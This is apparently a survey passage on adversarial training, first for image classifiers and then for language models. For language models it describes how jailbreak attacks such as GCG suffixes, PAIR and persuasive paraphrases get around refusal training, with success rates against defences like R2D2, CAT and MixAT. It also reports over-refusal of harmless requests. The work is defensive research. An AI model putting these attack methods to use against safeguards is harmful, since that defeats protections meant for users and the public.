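### Fine-tuning a network that is already robust

Another approach is to fine-tune a network that already resists one type of attack to resist others as well. Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, found that a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks lost much of its resistance to them after just one epoch of fine-tuning on ℓ1 examples.

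RAMP attacks each image under the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 limits and trains on the more harmful result. It leaves out ℓ2 attacks because the other two limits mostly cover them. For images that the network still classifies correctly under the ℓ∞ attack, RAMP also penalises the difference between the predictions under the two attacks, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This pushes the network to treat the ℓ1 example as it already treats the ℓ∞ one. For example, if there are two classes and the correct one has a probability of 0.8 under the ℓ∞ attack, the penalty is 0.53 when its probability under the ℓ1 attack is 0.3, but only 0.03 when it is 0.7.

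With ten-step attacks, this takes about 22 passes per update, two thirds as many as averaging over three attacks. Other methods pick one attack at random for each update and need only the usual 11 passes, but Jiang and Singh say these methods have lower union accuracy than worst-attack training.

After fine-tuning, RAMP reached up to 53.3% union accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet. An 18-layer network trained from scratch with RAMP had 81.2% clean accuracy and 44.6% union accuracy under AutoAttack. The union figure is lower than MSD's 47.0%, but Maini's group used a weaker test than AutoAttack, so the two methods cannot be ranked from these figures. RAMP's best CIFAR-10 result is 20 points below the accuracy of the leading network on the public leaderboard under the ℓ∞ limit alone, although that network had far more data and computation.

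### Attacks that combine several changes

An attacker can also apply two kinds of change to the same image, which union accuracy does not cover. Tramèr and Boneh split the attacker's budget between changing the image's pixels and slightly rotating and shifting the image. Their best CIFAR-10 network had 65.7% accuracy when the attacker had to choose one kind of change and 56.0% when the attacker could mix them. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6%.

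Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes had much less effect, reducing accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. A linear model suggests this is because combining half of each attack is no stronger than using the stronger attack alone. For example, if the full attacks shift the score by 3 and 2, half of each shifts it by 2.5. This reasoning does not apply to rotation, which moves pixels instead of adding to them.

### Colour attacks and specialist networks

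Tramèr and Boneh warn that the natural ensemble, which combines one network trained against each attack, may resist neither attack. Suppose there are two classes and, under the ℓ∞ attack, the network trained against it gives the correct class a probability of 0.70 while the other network gives it 0.05. The average is 0.375, which is below 0.5, so the ensemble chooses the wrong class. The ℓ1 attack can cause the same failure with the networks' roles reversed.

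Sending each image to the right specialist avoids this, provided that the system can identify the type of attack. *TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) does this within a single network. Pixel attacks mainly add fine patterns, while colour attacks shift whole areas, so a small classifier uses the mix of coarse and fine patterns in an image to predict which group of attacks it belongs to. The network then activates the layers trained for that group.

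They also give a reason why colour attacks conflict with pixel attacks. Suppose the first coordinate represents colour, and the network must respond to a useful direction (3, 4) with strength at least 20. The shortest gradient that meets this requirement is (2.4, 3.2), with length 4. A network that ignores colour needs the gradient (0, 5), with length 5, so an ℓ2 attacker gains 25% more from each unit of change. This argument covers only small changes.

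The table shows results for a 34-layer network on CIFAR-100, trained and tested on two norm-limited attacks and five colour attacks, including ACE. Xie and colleagues do not report union accuracy, but it cannot exceed the lowest of the seven results, shown in the last column.

| Method | Clean | ℓ∞ | ACE | Average of seven | Highest possible union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged attacks | 73.5% | 7.3% | 30.3% | 25.6% | 7.3% |
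| TRADES | 77.2% | 6.6% | 29.3% | 25.6% | 6.6% |
| RAMP | 51.3% | 25.5% | 2.9% | 13.3% | 1.8% |
| TaFD | 76.9% | 13.6% | 37.4% | 31.9% | 13.6% |

TaFD has the best balance, but its union accuracy (the share of images it classifies correctly under every attack) is at most 13.6%, which its average doesn't show. Its ℓ∞ accuracy is just over half the 25.5% achieved by training on that attack alone. Training also takes 77 passes per image instead of the usual 11, because it runs seven ten-step attacks on each one.

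Some of the baselines had erratic results. For example, MNG, another method for defending against several attacks, had 1.7% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 in the experiment with seven attacks but 39.9% in one with five. The choice of attacks may explain part of the difference, but unstable training could also contribute, so the margins over the baselines are uncertain.

The classifier that chooses the specialist layers is an obvious target for attack. Xie's group attacked it and the main network together, and found that misleading the classifier did not reduce robust accuracy. They suggest that an alteration becomes less harmful when it is disguised as another kind. However, their attack had to balance two goals. A stronger test would take each set of specialist layers in turn and search for an alteration that both activates those layers and causes a wrong prediction.

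In security applications, Zhang and colleagues use a different compromise between averaging and the worst case. They train one model on several attack methods and search for the weighting of those methods that makes the model most robust.

### Attacks absent from training

All the networks in the TaFD table were trained on the attacks used to test them. A second experiment in the paper added image distortions and attacks that follow the natural variation in the data, but the methods designed for several attacks were trained on those too. This experiment therefore tests whether those methods can learn a wider range of attacks, not whether they resist new ones.

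Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built ImageNet-UA, a benchmark for testing robustness to new attacks, including four they designed. They conclude that the defences of the time gave little robustness to attacks absent from training, and that testing only against ℓ∞ attacks gives a narrow view of robustness.

The more recent *RAMP* reports a union accuracy of 26.1% against a set of attacks absent from training. Jiang and Singh present this as a gain over earlier methods and argue that training on several norm limits helps with other changes. The network keeps some protection, but nearly three quarters of images remain vulnerable to at least one new attack.

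Perceptual adversarial training tries to defend against unknown attacks by changing the distance measure that limits the attacker. It uses LPIPS, which compares two images' activations inside a neural network and is meant to match human judgements of similarity. The attacker can then change many pixels by a large amount if the picture still looks much the same. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes this as the first adversarial training method its developers knew of that generalised to unforeseen attacks without refusing to classify some inputs.

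Training on a wide range of perturbations does not guarantee this kind of generalisation. PUAT trains on adversarial examples from a generative network with no fixed norm limit, but the network covers only the kinds of change it has learned to produce. Xie's group trained PUAT as a baseline using its original recipe, so the colour attacks were probably new to it. On CIFAR-10, it had 54.3% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks but only 1.2% under the colour attack ACE.

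### Shifted data without an attacker

*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) explains that greater robustness to ℓ2 attacks provably increases robustness to random noise, one kind of natural shift.

Suppose, for example, that the decision boundary near a CIFAR-10 image is flat and at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 per colour value moves the image about 14, or 28 times the distance to the boundary. Almost all of that movement is parallel to the boundary, so the noise crosses it in only 2.3% of cases. If the boundary were 0.1 away, the noise would cross it in 34% of cases.

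Unlike random noise, fog changes the whole picture in a consistent direction, and the change is usually far larger than any limit used in training. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* acknowledges that worst-case tests cannot measure robustness to natural changes when the distance used in training does not match those changes.

Jiang and Singh report 75.5% accuracy for RAMP on corrupted images, averaged over five levels of severity. The ordinary CIFAR-10 model on the public leaderboard has 73.46%, so the robust network's lead seems small, and the two tests may differ in detail. The lead is more impressive if the robust network has much lower clean accuracy than the ordinary model, as robust networks usually do.

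*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) offers a way to take clean accuracy into account. Across many ordinary models, accuracy on shifted data often rises linearly with accuracy on familiar data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the line predicts 72.5% on shifted images for an ordinary model with 95% clean accuracy and 60.5% for one with 87%. A robust model with 87% clean accuracy and 75% on shifted images is only 2.5 points better on those images than the ordinary model with 95%. But it is 14.5 points above the line's prediction for its own clean accuracy, a gain that clean accuracy does not explain.

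Where such a line holds, the best model on familiar data is also the best choice for shifted data. But the finding covers only ordinary accuracy, so robust accuracy on familiar images may not predict robust accuracy on shifted ones. A model can also perform well on unusual pictures and still be vulnerable to attacks, as the ordinary CLIP network was in the tests of ΔCLIP.

*RobustBench* cites a finding that adversarial training makes networks worse at detecting inputs unlike anything in their training data.

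### Curricula and distributionally robust training

The main experiments with dynamic and friendly training used attacks that limit the change to each pixel, in both training and testing, so they do not show whether the gains carry over to rotated, recoloured or foggy images. There is little reason to expect that they would, because a schedule that varies only the strength of one attack does not train the network on other kinds of change.

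*RAMP* reports that fifty epochs of ordinary training before adversarial training improved both clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD-20. This fits the finding that early weak attacks do no harm, but the test again used the same kind of attack as training. When RAMP trains a network from scratch, it uses ordinary training throughout, adding to each adversarial update the parts of an ordinary update that agree with it.

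Distributionally robust training may not protect a model against shifted data, because a shift such as fog can easily lie outside the Wasserstein limit. The fine-tuning results from Bai's group come from tests on attacks, not natural shifts.

### Whether robust networks categorise images as people do

A network that relied on the same features as people might also handle unfamiliar changes as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this indirectly by comparing networks' answers with people's. They took four robust ImageNet networks, with 42.2% to 62.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, and used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the networks confidently disagreed (one might answer "lion" and the other "race car"). Sixty people then chose between the two answers, with ten judging each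 picture.

On pictures designed to make two networks give opposite answers, each network agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85% to 87% of the time. The networks' average agreement had to be 50%, because a person must agree with exactly one of two opposite answers. But no network did clearly better than the others, as would be expected of a network that categorised images the way people do.

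Another 17 robust networks provide better evidence, because the researchers did not use them to make the pictures. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. This 14-point gap is much smaller than in the first comparison, but still substantial.

The study did not include ordinary networks, so it does not measure whether adversarial training brings a network closer to human judgement. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in which people tended to agree with the robust network when it and an ordinary one disagreed. Robust networks may therefore use some of the same features as people but still draw category boundaries differently.

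Among the 17 networks, those with higher accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack, higher clean accuracy or larger size did not agree with people significantly more often. Adversarial training constrains a network's answers only near its training images, and the generated pictures were far from those images.

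## Trials on language models

Applying adversarial training to language models changes both halves of the min-max objective. The attacker wants a forbidden answer, such as instructions for a crime, instead of a wrong label, and usually controls only the wording of the prompt. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model answer a request it has learned to refuse. Researchers measure robustness by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. A second language model usually judges the answers, because a harmful answer can take many forms.

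For the same reason, training cannot simply favour one correct label. The usual objective, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2024, has three parts:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)+\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)\big]$$

Here x is a harmful request, δ is the attacker's change to it, y is a refusal, and ŷ is the harmful answer the attacker wants. The first term makes the refusal more likely, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The third trains the model on ordinary requests x_u and their answers y_u, because without this term the model can lower its loss by refusing everything. Over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests, is the main drawback of adversarial training for language models, whereas for image classifiers it is lower accuracy on clean images.

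### Searching over tokens, embeddings or activations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker who appends 20 tokens to a prompt from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes. PGD cannot move through this set in small steps because no token lies halfway between two others. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the standard token search, uses gradients to shortlist replacements and then runs the model on many candidates to compare them.

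R2D2, the training method of Mazeika's group, saves its adversarial suffixes and improves them during training instead of starting each search afresh. It still needs 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes for each adversarial example, according to Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. Their own method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), needs ten of each. The model converts every token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and CAT applies ten gradient steps to those numbers. It limits the change to each embedding to 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) also attributes the method's efficiency to running projected gradient descent (PGD) on embeddings, which makes a search over prompts unnecessary.

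A full R2D2 run takes 165.6 million forward and backward computations, while CAT takes 234,000. CAPO, a variant by the same group that needs no ordinary training data, takes 552,960, which is the basis for the paper's claim of a 299-fold reduction. The saving in money is much smaller. *MixAT* (2025), which introduces a later method, estimates that an R2D2 run costs \$192 and a CAT run \$20 on models of the same size. This comparison is rough because the R2D2 estimate relies on the hardware and hours its developers reported, but the roughly tenfold difference in cost is more useful for budgeting than the 299-fold figure.

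This saving comes with weaker coverage of real attacks. A perturbed embedding generally matches no real token, so CAT trains partly on inputs that attackers couldn't type. It also misses inputs that they could, because replacing a word usually moves its embedding much farther than the limit allows, and a paraphrase can change every word. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether robustness to small embedding changes protects against new wording.

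Xhonneux and colleagues tested it on five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. CAT made all of them more robust on average against GCG and two attacks that rewrite the prompt, AutoDAN and PAIR, although PAIR still often succeeded against two of the models. Fine-tuning one model with CAPO but without the attack brought no gain, so the improvement came from the perturbations. An attack with one gradient step was about as effective as one with ten, but it damaged ordinary performance slightly more. The group also report a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under embedding attacks and under GCG, but their p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to only about four models.

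Latent adversarial training (LAT), which Casper and colleagues proposed in 2024, perturbs the activations in the network's hidden layers instead of the embeddings. The original attack did not aim at any particular harmful answer. A targeted version followed the same year, and the MixAT paper tested it alongside CAT and R2D2.

Their tests and those of Xhonneux's group give opposite results on which method better resists PAIR. Xhonneux and colleagues report that PAIR succeeded on 40% of requests against R2D2 and 10% against their own model, CAT, with both methods applied to Zephyr-7B. In the later tests, it succeeded on 7.5% against R2D2 and 42.5% against CAT. Both groups used the first 40 test requests from the HarmBench benchmark, and the later group used the published models. PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the prompt, so its strength depends on that model and on how many attempts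 it gets. Because results can differ this much between groups, a single success rate is weak evidence of how well a defence works.

### When a robust model refuses everything

Over-refusal is easy to miss because safety tests and knowledge tests usually format prompts differently. Chat models are designed to receive each message inside a template, a set of markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Safety tests usually include the template, but widely used knowledge tests such as MMLU usually omit it. A model can therefore refuse almost everything in conversation and still score well on MMLU.

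In the MixAT tests, R2D2 scored 56.1% on MMLU, compared with 56.2% for the undefended model. But it answered only 33.6% of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, which are written to resemble harmful ones, while the undefended model answered 98.8%. Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2 had learned to react partly to grammar. It refused a command to tell a story but told one when asked politely, and polite phrasing also got it to answer harmful requests. The training set consisted largely of commands, so refusing commands was an easy way to reduce the loss.

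CAPO addresses over-refusal through the loss itself. It measures how much training has raised the log-probability of the refusal relative to that of the harmful answer, compared with the original model. If this shift is h, the loss is

$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

where β is a constant that the developer chooses. The loss is lowest when h equals 1/(2β), so training has no reason to push the model any further. With β at 0.25, for example, the target is a shift of 2, and a shift of 5 is as bad as a shift of −1. One of the group's models, Phi-3-mini, withstood all their main attacks after this training. They tested only 40 requests, however, and a model that fails on 7% of requests would still pass such a test about one time in twenty.

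### Mixing paraphrases with embedding attacks

MixAT combines real rewordings with embedding perturbations. In half of the batches, it replaces each harmful request with a persuasive paraphrase (the PAP attack) and then perturbs the paraphrase's embeddings. In the other half, it perturbs the embeddings of the original request. The perturbation limit is no larger than in CAT, but for paraphrased requests the search starts from a point that a small perturbation of the original could not reach.

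The next table shows the results for Zephyr-7B. The last percentage column is the share of 40 harmful requests that succeeded either in plain form or with at least one of six attack methods. This corresponds to union accuracy for images, but counts the model's failures instead of its successes. DualAT trains on paraphrases and embedding perturbations in separate batches.

| Training | Harmless requests answered | GCG | PAP | At least one attack | Estimated cost |
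|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 85.0% | 87.5% | 100% | – |
| R2D2 (token search) | 33.6% | 0.0% | 65.0% | 77.5% | \$192 |
| CAT (embeddings) | 50.0% | 12.5% | 25.0% | 67.5% | \$20 |
| LAT (activations), KL version | 93.2% | 45.0% | 62.5% | 97.5% | \$8 |
| LAT (activations), SFT version | 38.4% | 20.0% | 30.0% | 52.5% | \$8 |
| Paraphrases only | 94.0% | 55.0% | 2.5% | 77.5% | \$9 |
| DualAT | 47.2% | 10.0% | 2.5% | 22.5% | – |
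| MixAT | 74.0% | 12.5% | 0.0% | 15.0% | \$11 |
| MixAT with some GCG | 56.4% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 7.5% | \$80 |

Training on a single kind of attack failed the same way it does with images. R2D2, which trains on token suffixes, stopped every GCG attack, but paraphrases still worked on 65% of requests. Training on paraphrases alone had the opposite result. In both cases, at least one attack succeeded on 77.5% of requests. Training on two kinds of attack together reduced that figure to between 15% and 22.5%, by far the largest gain from any variant tested on language models.

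There is weaker evidence that perturbing paraphrases works better than alternating between the two attacks. The 7.5-point gap between MixAT and DualAT is only three requests out of 40, and a standard 95% interval for MixAT's 15% runs from about 7% to 29%. (The paper's text gives 12.5%, which is one request fewer.) MixAT also answered many more harmless requests than DualAT on this model, but on Llama3-8B the gap was only 7 points.

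Whether MixAT gives a better balance between robustness and usefulness depends on the model. After MixAT training, the three other models in the main comparison, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, answered only 40% to 47% of harmless requests, about the same as with CAT or fewer. At least one attack succeeded on 25%, 15% and 7.5% of harmful requests respectively, compared with at least 82.5% for CAT. A published LAT version of Llama3-8B was less robust than the MixAT version, with at least one attack succeeding on 40% of harmful requests rather than 25%, but it answered 63.6% of harmless requests, compared with 40.0% for MixAT. When MixAT's developers tried to reproduce the published LAT model with LAT's own code, their version was much less robust.

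MixAT ran for fewer updates than CAT (300 against 760), but each update took longer, at about 48 seconds against 32 on the same two graphics processors. Adding GCG examples to only a tenth of the training mix made the run almost eight times as long.

One MixAT experiment bears on ensemble adversarial training, in which some of the adversarial examples come from fixed models. The group generated all the examples once, on the original model, and reused them throughout training. With these fixed examples, at least one attack succeeded on 25% of requests for Zephyr-7B, up from 12.5%, and on 52.5% for Llama3-8B, up from 25%. The fixed examples thus became a poor substitute for attacks on the current model as training changed it. Tramèr's group used several fixed models and kept some attacks on the current one, so the result does not rule out their method for text, but it gives no reason to replace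 current attacks entirely.

The group's training changes the model through a small set of added weights, which a developer can scale up or down afterwards. Scaling them to between half and full strength kept most of the robustness, while scaling them above full strength caused much more over-refusal. The group also tested ten attempts at each request. As the model's answers became more random, the average attack success rate barely changed, but the chance of at least one harmful answer rose. A test that samples one answer per request therefore understates the risk from an attacker who can try again.

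### What model size buys

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence on scale in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025). They turned language models into classifiers so that every input had a right answer and models of very different ability could be compared. They used ten Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. The six classification tasks were to detect spam, judge film reviews, choose the more helpful of two conversations, choose the more harmless of two conversations, check whether two passwords match, and compare the lengths of two words. A seventh task tested whether Qwen2.5 chat models refused harmful requests.

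Increasing model size alone did not reliably improve robustness. On film reviews, GCG attacks succeeded on almost every example against the smallest Pythia model and on fewer than 20% against the largest. On spam, attack success was higher at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million, and size made no difference on the word-length task. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on two of their four classification tasks. The larger chat models refused more consistently under attack, but they had already had safety training, so that trend does not isolate the effect of size.

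Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers adversarially in rounds. In each round they attacked 200 fresh examples with GCG, added the resulting adversarial examples to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the clean data. After five rounds, attack success on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% at every model size. Accuracy on clean data usually stayed the same or rose, unlike in most image experiments.

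Attack strength followed a curriculum. In round r of R, the number of GCG steps was

$$k=8+\frac{r}{R}\,(64-8)$$

so a model trained for eight rounds faced 36 steps in round 4 and 64 in round 8. Image curricula start gently because an untrained network cannot yet learn from strong attacks. Here the purpose was to keep up with the defence, since an attack of constant strength hardly ever succeeded in later rounds. The group report no comparison of final robustness with and without the schedule.

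The schedule also complicates one of their main conclusions, that larger models need fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness. To keep total compute similar across sizes, the largest Pythia model trained for 5 rounds and the smallest for 60. By round 4, the largest was therefore training against attacks of about 53 steps and the smallest against attacks of about 12. Some of the larger models' apparent advantage could come from having trained against strong attacks sooner. The larger models also needed more total computation to reach the same robustness.

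### Transfer to other attacks

Training against GCG also made models more robust to BEAST, a weaker attack that builds its suffix token by token, in proportion to the robustness gained against GCG. The models were also more robust to GCG run for 128 steps, twice the maximum used in training. Robustness transferred poorly from weaker attacks to GCG. Training on random suffixes reduced GCG's success rate only from above 95% to below 75% on small models, and by less on large ones.

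The position of the attack mattered more than its strength. In training, the adversarial tokens always came at the end of the text. When Howe and colleagues inserted them 90% of the way through a message instead, large models kept most of their robustness, while some small ones stopped improving. When the tokens came at the start, no model of any size reliably resisted them. Only the position of the ten tokens had changed, so the defence the models learned was partly specific to the position used in training. Howe and colleagues ran the start-of-text test only once per model because it took much more computation.

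### How attack and defence costs grow

Attackers and defenders can both use more compute, so Howe and colleagues asked how much extra each needs to hold attack success at 2%. At every model size, when the defender doubled the compute for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than twice as much compute to keep up. The slope of attack compute against defence compute on logarithmic axes was therefore below 1. With a slope of 0.5, for instance, a hundredfold increase in defence compute would force only a tenfold increase in attack compute.

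This compares growth rates, not total compute. The defender trains the model once, while the attacker needs compute for every input. In one spam experiment, adversarial training used 0.001% of the pretraining compute. An attacker who used a tenth of the adversarial training compute on a single message succeeded half the time before that training and less than 10% of the time afterwards. Attackers gain ground as both sides scale up, but they start from a position where fooling one filter once can take a sizeable fraction of the compute used for adversarial training.

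Larger models also shifted the curves in the defender's favour, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually win if this trend continues. That extrapolates from open classifiers and ten-token suffixes, and assumes that the attacker keeps using the kind of attack seen in training. When the tokens moved to a new position, the defender's slope got worse. The group also note that training on embedding or activation attacks would take less compute than training on GCG attacks, which could change the balance between attacker and defender.

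### Short suffixes against long attacks

A curriculum for a language model can also vary the length of the adversarial text. Long suffixes make stronger attacks but take longer to search for. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, argue that training on short suffixes does much to protect a model against long ones.

Their proof concerns a much simpler system, a one-layer linear transformer that predicts a number from worked examples in its prompt. The attacker adds M further examples and shifts each by a limited amount. If training uses M_train such examples and the test M_test, the part of the error bound that depends on them is of order

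$$N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}$$

where N is the number of original examples. Doubling the training length multiplies the denominator by 16, so the test length can grow fourfold before the bound gets worse. By this rule, if 10 tokens in training were enough against suffixes of 30, then 20 would be enough against 120.

To test the idea, the group trained five chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120. GCG's success rate rose with the ratio of the square root of the test suffix length to the training suffix length (√M_test/M_train), with correlations above 0.7 for all five models. Training on 20-token suffixes cut attack success by at least 30% at every test length. But the correlation is only weak evidence for the square root, because any measure that rises with test length and falls with training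 length would tend to correlate with success. For BEAST and another suffix attack, GCQ, the correlation was significant on only some of the models, and for GCQ on Llama-3-8B it was zero.

Training Vicuna-7B on 20-token suffixes instead of 50-token ones cut the training time by about a third, from 20.4 hours to 13.8. The longer suffixes also gave no extra protection against PAIR, an attack that rewrites the request instead of adding a suffix to it. PAIR's success rate against Vicuna-7B was 84% before the training, 42% after training on 20-token suffixes and 55% after training on 50-token ones.

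This suggests that a curriculum of growing suffix lengths could stop well short of the longest suffix an attacker might use, although each run used a single length and so did not test a curriculum. *PRM-Free Security Alignment of Large Models via Red Teaming and Adversarial Training* (Du, 2025) includes a curriculum in a larger training framework and claims a 61% reduction in cost. That reduction is relative to methods that score each step of a model's reasoning, so it does not measure the curriculum's contribution.

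### Requests unlike those in training

Stronger attacks on the training requests do not help if users send different kinds of request. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) makes this point by noting that the standard objective minimises the average worst-case loss on a finite set of requests, while safety depends on the same average over all the requests a model may receive. The paper argues that earlier work concentrated on the attack and did not address the gap between the two averages.

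R2D2's response to polite requests is an example of that gap. Statistical bounds such as those of Birrell and Shen shrink as the number of training examples grows, but they assume that the examples are a random sample of the inputs the model will receive. Training requests written mostly as commands do not meet that assumption, and adding more commands would not fix the problem.

Distributionally robust optimisation is designed to handle shifts in the data, but it would work against rewordings only if its distance measure treated a command and its polite version as close together. A Wasserstein ball defined by small embedding changes would exclude most rewordings, just as CAT's limit does. None of the trials in the CAT, MixAT, scaling and suffix-length papers used a distributionally robust objective, so they provide no evidence for or against it.

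### Deployed models

All these trials used open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Howe and colleagues call adversarial training an industry-standard way to improve robustness, and expect that the developers of leading models combine it with other defences, such as separate models that screen prompts and answers. An outside tester cannot tell which of these defences made a commercial product refuse a request. To compare variants, a developer would have to test two versions of a model that differ only in their adversarial training, with the screening models switched off. Its system card (the document that describes a new model and its tests) would have to include how often attacks succeeded against each version and the share of harmless requests each refused.
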